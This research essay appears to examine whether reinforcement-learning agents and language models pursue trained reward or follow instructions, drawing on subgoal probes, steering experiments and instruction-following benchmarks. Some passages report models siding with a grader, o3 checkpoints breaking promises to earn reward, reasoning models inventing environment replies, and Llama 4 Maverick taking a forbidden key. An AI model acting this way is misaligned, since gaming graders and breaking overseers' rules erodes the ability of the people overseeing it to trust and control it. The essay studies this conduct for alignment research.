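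Adding walls can change how much return an agent loses by visiting a subgoal, even when the subgoal stays in the same place. Suppose the experimenter puts walls on three sides of G at (4,4). If only the top side is open, the shortest route takes 10 steps and the route through C takes 12, so visiting C reduces the return by 19%. If only the bottom is open, the two routes take 8 and 14 steps, and the reduction is 47%. The walk from the start to C is six steps in both layouts, and every straight-line distance is the same. An agent that only avoids distant subgoals would therefore go to C equally often in both. If the tested agent goes there more often when the top is open, it is responding to the length of the whole route. The layouts should be new to the agent, so that it can't have memorized what to do in each one during training.

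Even then, the agent may simply prefer short routes. We can test this by offering the agent a choice between a path that always takes 10 steps and one that takes either 2 or 20, with equal probability. An agent that minimises its average number of steps will take the certain path, because the gamble averages 11 steps. An agent that maximises its expected discounted return will gamble, because a reward after 2 steps is discounted so little that the gamble's expected return is 0.47, compared with 0.35 for the certain path.

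The test could also vary the size of the reward. Suppose the flag displays the reward at G, this reward varies during training, and the agent also earns a bonus of 0.5 for reaching its subgoal. By the same calculation as for the earlier subgoal bonus, the agent should go to C only when the reward at G is below about 1.8. It should go to a subgoal at (0,5), which is a smaller detour, when the reward at G is below about 3.6. An agent that responds only to distance would ignore the number on the flag. An agent that learned in training to refuse C when the reward at G was high might have stored a rule about that cell. It would be more informative to test (0,5) on an agent that has never practised refusing that subgoal, and see whether it switches near 3.6.

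### Changing a suspected value inside the network

If the experimenter has access to the network, they can look for activity that tracks the expected reward, reduce that activity, and name C again. If the planning explanation is right, the agent should become more willing to go to C. It should visit B about as often as before, since going there loses it no reward, and it should still be able to find its way around. If an edit of the same size to unrelated activity has the same effect, the experimenter has only disrupted the agent.

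The activity may track something other than reward. Subtracting the "cheese vector" made the maze agent act as if the cheese were absent, which could mean that the vector represented the cheese's location instead of its value. Many agents trained with policy gradients also have a second output that estimates the return. This output helps with training but doesn't choose actions, so editing it alone would leave the agent's path unchanged, whatever the policy represents.

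Højmark and colleagues report some evidence of this kind for a language model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Anthropic found that when researchers steered the model's internal activity away from its representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell, which shows that the representation affects what the model does.

*General agents contain world models* warns that such tests can be circular when used to show that an agent has a model of its environment. Researchers often edit an agent's internal picture of the world and take sensible adaptation as proof of such a model, but expecting the agent to adapt sensibly already assumes that it has a causal model. Researchers testing for a suspected value therefore need to state in advance which choices should change and which shouldn't, and count the prediction as wrong if the agent changes in some other way.

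### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Inferring a reward from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning, and Ng and Russell published algorithms for it in 2000. Its basic difficulty is that many rewards fit the same policy. Raising the reward at G from 1 to 10 leaves the best route unchanged. If every reward is 0, every policy is optimal, including the agent's.

More surprisingly, an agent that always refuses C might be acting perfectly under a reward that pays for visiting C. Suppose the agent gets 4.5 for entering C, pays 5 for leaving it, and pays 0.5 for each step it stays there. If it enters on step $n$ and leaves on the next, these amounts add

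$$\gamma^n \times 4.5 - \gamma^{n+1} \times 5 = 0$$

to its return when $\gamma = 0.9$. Staying longer doesn't change the total. The visit still delays the reward at G, so the best route is still the direct one. An observer who saw only the agent's path could not tell this reward from the original.

Fitting a reward to an agent's behaviour also doesn't show that the agent represents one. *General agents contain world models* points out that some utility function and set of beliefs will fit even an agent that acts entirely at random. Similarly, the agent that walks to an empty (4,4) out of habit behaves optimally for a reward at (4,4).

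Observing the agent in more environments helps identify its reward. The same paper cites a 2016 result by Amin and Singh that the reward can be fully determined only from the best policy in each of several environments. But new layouts wouldn't reveal the rewards at C, because those cancel in any layout.

The main theorem in *General agents contain world models* may seem to offer a way out, because it recovers something hidden from an agent's choices between goals. The method gives the agent an either-or goal, such as a choice between two outcomes that can't both happen, and watches its first action. A competent agent goes for whichever outcome it is more likely to achieve, so enough of these choices reveal how likely each action is to lead to each state. If an agent fails with a probability at most a fraction $\delta$ worse than the best possible on every goal of up to $n$ stages, the error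 in an estimated probability $P$ is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For example, with $P = 0.5$, $n = 51$ and $\delta = 0$, the estimate is within 0.1 of the true value. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the average error fell as agents learned to handle longer goals, even though each agent failed completely at some of them.

What the method recovers is a model of the environment. The experimenter supplies the goals, so the choices contain no information about a reward that the agent might have of its own. The theorem also shows only that the policy encodes the model, without showing that the agent uses it to plan. An agent that can reach any cell on request, in any order, may therefore contain a good map of the grid, but that doesn't tell us why it refuses C. (The theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole state. A 2026 follow-up, *General Agents Contain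 World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, takes up the case where it doesn't.)

### The dispute over reward as a target

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner uses a stricter test than whether an agent overrides a subgoal. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses getting reward without finishing its task over finishing the task without getting reward. An agent can meet this definition without explicitly representing reward. A conflict probe on the example grid can't show whether an agent meets it, because reaching G both finishes the task and brings the reward.

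Turner expects few agents to pass, because reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and an agent that is putting rubbish in a bin is mostly processing information about rubbish and bins. If that agent later works out that a button delivers its reward, it has no established tendency to press it. Pressing it would also make the agent more inclined to press buttons and less inclined to put rubbish away.

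Turner argues that selecting for high reward in training need not produce agents that seek reward, just as evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that pursue it. In a note added in 2023, he limits the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly instead of learning a model of the environment to plan with.

According to the forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern argues that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. AlphaZero, which plays board games by searching ahead and estimating who will win, is a clear case. Its designers built it to compare moves by their expected result, so planning is the right explanation when such a system rejects a move with a worse expected result.

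Part of the disagreement is about what "target" means. *two notions of a goal target states vs success metrics* distinguishes the states an agent steers towards from the measure that scores its learning. Once training stops, the fixed policy still steers but no longer learns. A learning algorithm can therefore maximise reward while the policy it produces aims at something else. Steering and learning are harder to separate in a system that keeps learning while it acts.

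Turner's essay leaves open what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a language model. Such a model has already been trained on text about rewards and graders, so it can reason about them early enough for reinforcement learning to strengthen that reasoning. Turner has since said that he considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, partly for this reason, though he still doesn't expect it to arise on its own from ordinary training.

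The o3 results partly support the critics. In tests of coding style, where the grader and another authority preferred different quotation marks or different kinds of loop, later checkpoints sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, on average across 14 sets of tasks. The model's choices changed much less when the conflict didn't involve the grader. Something in the model that concerns the grader evidently affects its choices. But breaking the promise also finished the task, and code with the grader's preferred quotation marks still works. Neither test offered reward without task completion, so neither meets Turner's definition. Højmark and colleagues also count a model as reward-seeking whether it values approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

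### What obedience leaves open

An agent that obeys a costly subgoal may still represent its reward. A large enough bonus at C makes going there the best plan for an agent that calculates every return correctly. Under reward hiding, a worker receives all its reward at the subgoal and may represent that reward well. The late o3 checkpoint kept its promise in 91% of runs when the documents said the grader rewarded honesty. Someone who saw only those runs might have concluded that the model cared more about promises than reward.

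An agent that obeys a subgoal no matter how much reward it loses may also have mistaken a means for an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows how much damage this can do, using an environment with three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, which has a reward of 0 and takes a long time to leave. From there it can move to an instrumental goal, where the reward is −1, and then to the terminal goal, where the reward is a large number $M$, before returning to the common state. It can also stay at the instrumental goal indefinitely.

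Suppose $M$ is 100 and a full circuit takes 100 steps, with one step at each goal. Repeating the circuit earns an average of (100 − 1)/100 = 0.99 per step. Suppose the designers then mistakenly give the instrumental goal a reward of 5, because reaching it usually leads to something good. Under the mistaken reward, repeating the circuit earns 1.05 per step, while staying at the instrumental goal earns 5. An agent that maximises the mistaken reward stays there forever and earns −1 per step under the true reward, the worst possible result.

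Marklund and colleagues describe the mistake as a mixture of the true reward $r$ with the value $V$, which measures how much future reward a state leads to:

$$\hat{r} = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V$$

Here $\beta$ is the degree of confusion between the two, unrelated to the $\beta$ for human error above. They prove that however small $\beta$ is, the agent will stay at the instrumental goal if $M$ is large enough and the common state takes long enough to leave. The confusion can arise when designers learn a reward from people's choices. People choose partly for what comes later, but a common learning method assumes they consider only the reward collected so far. In the simplest case, where people compare single moves, the method learns $V$, apart from a constant.

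These results concern a mistaken reward rather than obedience, but training an agent to follow subgoals could produce a similar mistake. Designers reward visits to subgoals because those visits are usually useful, and the agent may come to seek the subgoals for their own sake. On the example grid, it would then go to C however much reward it lost at G, and it would score perfectly on a test of obedience. Cancelling the instruction once the agent reaches C would help reveal this, since an agent that treats C as a step on the way should leave for G. The experimenter can also measure how often the agent goes to C without being told to, before and after subgoal training. If the rate rises a lot, at least some of the agent's apparent obedience comes from an attraction to C.

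## Language models trained on outcomes and told how to proceed

A language model has no separate input for a subgoal, so someone who wants a mathematics problem solved with the working in French has to put both requests in the same text. On the example grid, this would be like handing the agent a note with the instruction "get to (4,4), but visit C first". If the agent then walks straight to (4,4), it may be heading for the place where it earned reward in training, or it may be following only the first half of the note.

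### What a language model's terminal objective is

Developers train a language model in stages, each with its own objective. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of documents. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example responses, many of which follow a user's instructions. Reinforcement learning then rewards some of the model's own responses more than others. No single stage determines what the finished model does, and some stages train it to obey.

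The closest equivalent to the reward at G is the outcome reward in reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. A program gives the model 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) explains that this reinforces any reasoning that leads to a correct answer. A model can consistently earn reward while relying on incorrect intermediate steps, according to *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026). Following an instruction about how to carry out the steps therefore affects the reward only if it changes the chance of a correct answer.

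For an agent that acts over many steps, the outcome is usually a finished task. Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026), in *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, train a web-browsing agent with a reward of 1 when another model judges the task complete. They add smaller rewards for milestones, but the milestones are meant to lead to the goal, so the agent doesn't practise giving up one for the other. Diao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *HIPIF*, combine a reward for the final outcome with penalties for faulty subgoals, such as one that mentions an object that isn't there. Their agent proposes its own subgoals, so the results don't show how it would treat subgoals set by someone else.

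### When a conflict in the prompt involves the trained reward

If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, with no discounting, the expected return is the probability of a correct answer. The compliance cost of an instruction is then the highest achievable probability minus the highest probability achievable while following the instruction. This is zero for most formatting instructions. For example, a perfect solver could write its working in capital letters and still get the answer right. Such instructions resemble cell B, which tests responsiveness. A strict word limit on a hard problem may be more like cell C, if no solver could reliably solve the problem in so few words.

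Even when obeying the word limit really does make a correct answer less likely, a model that breaks the limit may not be pursuing its trained reward. The user also asked for the right answer, so the model may be following the prompt. One way to distinguish these explanations is to give the same prompts to a model before and after outcome training. The request for a correct answer is the same both times, so any change in behaviour must come from the training. Training two copies on the same problems with different rewards, as Jain and colleagues did with their navigation agents, would be better still. Without a comparison of this kind, the experimenter learns only which of two conflicting instructions the model follows.

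### Compliance before and after outcome training

In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) made the before-and-after comparison using MathIF, a collection of 420 mathematics problems ranging from primary school to international competition level. Each problem comes with one, two or three instructions that a program can check, such as answering in fewer than 500 words, avoiding commas or ending with a set phrase. On the main score, a response complies only if it meets all of its instructions. Qwen3-14B did best of the 23 reasoning models tested, complying in 50.7% of cases.

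They also trained four smaller models themselves with reinforcement learning on about 40,000 mathematics problems, rewarding correct answers. The table gives compliance on MathIF and average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Compliance, before → after | Accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.0% → 9.5% | 1.2% → 14.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.0% → 10.5% | 13.6% → 28.4% |
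| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 9.3% → 8.3% | 18.9% → 24.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 9.8% → 7.9% | 20.7% → 32.6% |

Compliance fell in all four models, but only the drop in Qwen2.5-7B is large enough to distinguish from chance. Qwen2.5-7B gave 23 fewer compliant responses out of 420, while the others gave 2, 4 and 8 fewer.

The outcome reward may not have caused the drop. When Fu and colleagues instead trained Qwen2.5-7B to imitate 18,000 worked solutions from a stronger model, its compliance fell further, to 7.9%. When they then added reinforcement learning, accuracy rose by 8 to 12 points in each of the four models, while the number of compliant responses changed by at most 3. If the outcome reward made models ignore instructions to get correct answers, this step should have lowered compliance, although compliance of around 8% could not fall much further.

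The MathIF scores include responses that would have complied without the instruction. For example, a short answer has fewer than 500 words whether or not anyone asked for that. A model that complies 8% of the time may therefore hardly be responding to its instructions at all. Subtracting a baseline rate, measured on the same problems without the instructions, would show how much compliance the instructions produce.

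The length of the reasoning is another possible cause. Fu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B further on outcomes with different limits on response length, and gave no reward to responses that exceeded the limit. With a limit of about 1,000 tokens, compliance rose from 17.1% to 19.0% and accuracy fell from 36.1% to 28.7%. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, compliance fell to 14.3% and accuracy rose to 39.8%. Compliance therefore moved in opposite directions under the same reward for correct answers, although the final rates differ by only 20 responses.

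Long reasoning can lower compliance without any further training. When Fu and colleagues made the same model keep reasoning by inserting the word "Wait" each time it was about to stop, it followed fewer of its instructions. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) reports that prompting models to reason step by step can make them worse at following instructions. It also reports that the models give less attention (the measurable weight a network places on each part of its input) to the instructions while writing the response. These results fit the weak-input explanation from the previous section, which doesn't require the model to be pursuing a reward.

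Fu and colleagues also ran something close to a competence control by repeating the instruction at the end of the reasoning. This raised Qwen3-32B's compliance from 43.8% to 59.3%, so the model could comply in many of the cases where it otherwise hadn't. Its accuracy fell from 70.0% to 63.8%, which might suggest that complying made it less accurate.

### Whether complying lowers accuracy

Adding instructions to the MathIF problems lowered accuracy in 21 of the 23 models. Accuracy fell from 72.6% to 70.0% for Qwen3-32B and from 59.8% to 36.4% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Fu and colleagues take this as evidence of a trade-off between reasoning and obedience.

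Complying can't account for all of the loss, however. One model, DeepScaler-1.5B-Preview, lost 21.9 points of accuracy but fully complied in only 14.5% of cases. Even if every compliant response had lost a correct answer, at least 7 points of the loss would have come from responses that broke an instruction.

Fu and colleagues also sorted the responses of four models by correctness and compliance. Responses that were both correct and compliant were rarer than responses that were only one or the other. They interpret this as models sacrificing one aim for the other, but we would expect the same pattern if correctness and compliance were unrelated. For example, Qwen3-0.6B was correct in 32% of cases and compliant in 28%. If these were independent, 9% of responses would be both, 23% only correct and 19% only compliant.

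Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, found a way to add instructions that a model could follow while still solving the task. They took tasks that a model had already solved and extracted five features of its successful response, such as its length, method and a word it used. They gave the model the same task again with those features as instructions. The original response already satisfied the instructions, so the model had at least one correct way to comply.

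The models still failed some of the tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 96.7% of the mathematics problems again, 92.6% of the programming tasks and 85.0% of the questions that required combining several facts. Qwen3-32B solved 91.3%, 78.1% and 73.9%, respectively. Simply having instructions in the prompt can therefore reduce accuracy.

Some of these failures would have happened anyway, because a model that solves a problem once may not solve it again. Qi and colleagues checked this by rewriting the mathematics problems at greater length without adding instructions. Across six models, the average failure rate was 5.4% with the longer wording and 10.6% with the instructions, so about half of the apparent effect of the instructions in mathematics was present without them.

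The same problem affects any attempt to measure what a language model gives up by obeying. To estimate the loss from a word limit, an experimenter should compare accuracy under the limit with accuracy under an instruction of similar length that the model's usual response already meets. That difference would be a better estimate than the whole drop in accuracy.

### Instructions about the reasoning itself

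MathIF's instructions mostly concern the response, which the user sees. *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tests instructions about the reasoning that a model writes before its response. These are closer to telling an agent which route to take, because an outcome reward depends only on the final answer, however the model reaches it. *ReasonIF* combines 300 questions in mathematics, science and common sense with six kinds of instruction, such as reasoning in a given language, in capital letters or within a word limit.

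Six open models followed the instructions in 15.6% of their reasoning traces, on average. They followed them in 57.3% of cases when the instructions applied to working shown in the response instead. The models could therefore often produce the required format. But in the second condition they could reason freely before writing up the result, so their success doesn't show that they could solve the problem while reasoning in that format.

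The average also combines very different results. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) warns of this problem with instruction-following scores in general. DeepSeek-R1 followed every instruction about the language of its reasoning, but no model ever reasoned in JSON (a structured data format) or entirely in capitals. GPT-OSS-120B produced JSON in 75% of its responses when told to, so not knowing the format can't explain why it never reasoned in JSON.

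Kwon and colleagues set the word limit so that 20% of a model's reasoning traces would meet it without the instruction, so a score of 20% suggests no effect. In the published collection, though, the limits come from GPT-OSS-120B, which usually wrote the shortest traces, so other models would meet them by accident less often. The baseline for the language instruction is 27%, because a model that always reasoned in English would satisfy the 14 of 52 prompts that asked for English. All six models scored above 27%, but the lift would be close to zero for a model only slightly above it.

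The models complied less on harder sets of questions. Across the five sets, the correlation between a model's accuracy and its compliance averaged 0.78, and it stayed positive after Kwon and colleagues controlled for the length of the reasoning. A model that weighed its reward might behave this way if instructions interfered more with hard problems. MathIF provides some evidence against that explanation. In the four models that Fu and colleagues examined, instructions reduced accuracy by a larger percentage on the easiest problems than on the hardest.

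Kwon and colleagues suggest that outcome training may cause the low compliance, but they didn't compare models before and after it. They fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on 238 examples of compliant reasoning, which raised its compliance from 11% to 27% and lowered its accuracy from 77% to 73%. With 715 more examples, compliance reached 44% and accuracy fell to 68%. They attribute the lost accuracy to overfitting, since the training examples differed from the test questions, so the drop doesn't measure how much accuracy the model loses by complying.

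In *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits*, Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) raised compliance much further. They let Qwen3-32B reason until it first broke its instruction, replaced the text at that point with a correction averaging less than two tokens, and let the model continue. They repeated this until the reasoning complied, then trained the model mainly on the corrections. The table compares this method with reinforcement learning that rewarded compliant reasoning.

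| Measure | Before | Reward for compliance | Small corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance on ReasonIF | 13% | 64% | 97% |
| Compliance with kinds of instruction not used in training | 2% | 30% | 34% |
| Answer accuracy with the instruction removed | 96% | 91% | 95% |

Corrections this small are unlikely to teach a model a language or how to write in capitals, so the model probably had much of the ability already. It improved less on new kinds of instruction, which suggests that it also learned something specific to the ones it practised. Training did little damage to the model's mathematics, but the accuracy scores come from runs without the instruction, so the model might still make more mistakes while complying.

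As with the navigation agent rewarded for keeping to the described route, a high score after such training isn't evidence that the model would give up a correct answer to follow its instructions.

### Deleting the easier subgoal

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) provide a more direct competence control in *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*. They tested decision models, which choose from a list of options and give each a probability, in ALFWorld, a text simulation of a household. Some tasks require heating, cooling or cleaning an object before putting it somewhere, and the models often put the object down too early.

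Liu and colleagues collected 116 states in which the agent was already at the destination, holding an object it still had to heat, cool or clean. Putting the object down would take one action, while heating a mug would take a trip to the microwave and back. The researchers asked each model for its next action twice, once with the full goal ("put a heated mug on the side table") and once with the placement removed ("heat a mug"). The table gives the results for a model called JEV.

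| Next action | Full goal | Placement deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Towards heating, cooling or cleaning | 14.6% | 77.6% |
| Putting the object down | 63.8% | 2.5% |
| Anything else | 21.6% | 19.9% |

This is a good competence control because only the goal changed, while the room, history, available actions and number of steps left stayed the same. Almost all the probability that left the easier action went to the required one, so JEV could usually identify the required step. The other five models shifted in the same direction. Reminding the models to consider dependencies between the requirements changed their success rates by only −2.8 to 5.2 points, so a general reminder didn't remove the problem.

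The control covers only the choice of the next action. A model that sets off for the microwave might still fail to heat the mug or bring it back. The 14.6% also has no baseline. Getting one would require a third version of the goal that keeps the placement and omits the heating. If JEV still gave heating a few percent probability with that version, that much of its response to the full goal would not be due to the instruction.

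However, the experiment doesn't test trained reward. Both subgoals were in the prompt, and JEV's developer hasn't disclosed how it was trained, so outsiders don't know what outcome its training rewarded. The required step also doesn't conflict with finishing the task. An agent that puts down a cold mug hasn't finished the task, so an outcome reward would favour heating the mug first. Liu and colleagues cite results for a small language model trained only on task success, which completed between 60% and 85% of each type of task with a required first step, compared with 11% to 19% for JEV. In this environment, rewarding the outcome seems to teach an agent to take the less convenient step.

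A conflict probe would need a step that makes success less likely. For example, the experimenter could tell the agent to inspect every cupboard before heating the mug when it has too few actions left to do both. The agent would have to give up the task to follow the instruction. Running the test on the small model before and after it is trained on outcomes would show whether the reward had changed its choice.

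### Performance relative to ability

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, built ability into the score itself. They define goal-directedness as how far a model uses its abilities towards a given goal:

$$\text{GD} = \frac{\text{actual return} - \text{return from random actions}}{\text{return if it fully used its abilities} - \text{return from random actions}}$$

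In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement contains random error. To estimate what the model could achieve, Everitt and colleagues first asked it just to estimate the height of a block and recorded its errors. They then simulated choosing the two tallest blocks with errors of that size. Suppose random pairs average 15 cm, the simulation averages 17 cm and the model's towers average 16.5 cm. The model's towers are 1.5 cm taller than random pairs, and the simulation's are 2 cm taller, so its goal-directedness is 1.5/2, or 75%.

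A score well below 100% suggests that a model could have done better. A model that measures badly can still score 100% if it does as well as its measurements allow. The ratio, like a lift divided by the room for improvement, becomes unreliable when the denominator is small, for instance when the model's full ability is barely better than chance.

All eight models took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Most weren't fully goal-directed; Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. When Everitt and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it", its towers improved but were still worse than its abilities allowed. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the results exclude models with built-in reasoning, which often invented the environment's replies.

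Everitt and colleagues tested only the goal in the prompt. They note that developers may also have trained the models to give short outputs and finish quickly, which would conflict with measuring a block many times. If so, a low score might mean that this training outweighed the instructions. The models might also have had trouble keeping track of a larger task. Comparing models trained with and without a reward for brevity would help separate these explanations.

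Potham's grid experiments used a different comparison, running each layout with and without a safety rule in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions. The user's message gave the task of reaching the green square. The comparison doesn't involve a trained reward, but it does separate following a rule from reaching the goal while following it. o4-mini followed the rules in every run but reached the goal in only about 40% of the runs where a compliant route existed. Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking followed them in 97% of runs, but its success rate in layouts with a compliant route fell from over 80% without the rules to 20% with them.

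A model could also show high compliance because it is unable to break the rule. One rule forbade picking up a blue key. Llama 4 Scout obeyed it in 95% of 40 runs, and Llama 4 Maverick in only 30%. Potham explains that Scout generally failed to carry out the pick-up action, which largely accounts for its compliance. Maverick could pick up the key and did so in 28 runs. The key was needed to reach the goal in only 20 of the 40 runs, so Maverick broke the rule at least 8 times when it could have finished the task without the key.

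The published compliance rates cover only the runs with the rule. If Scout also left the key alone in about 95% of the runs without the rule, it had no measurable effect on Scout's behaviour. As a competence control, the experimenter could ask each model to pick up the key in a layout where nothing forbids it.
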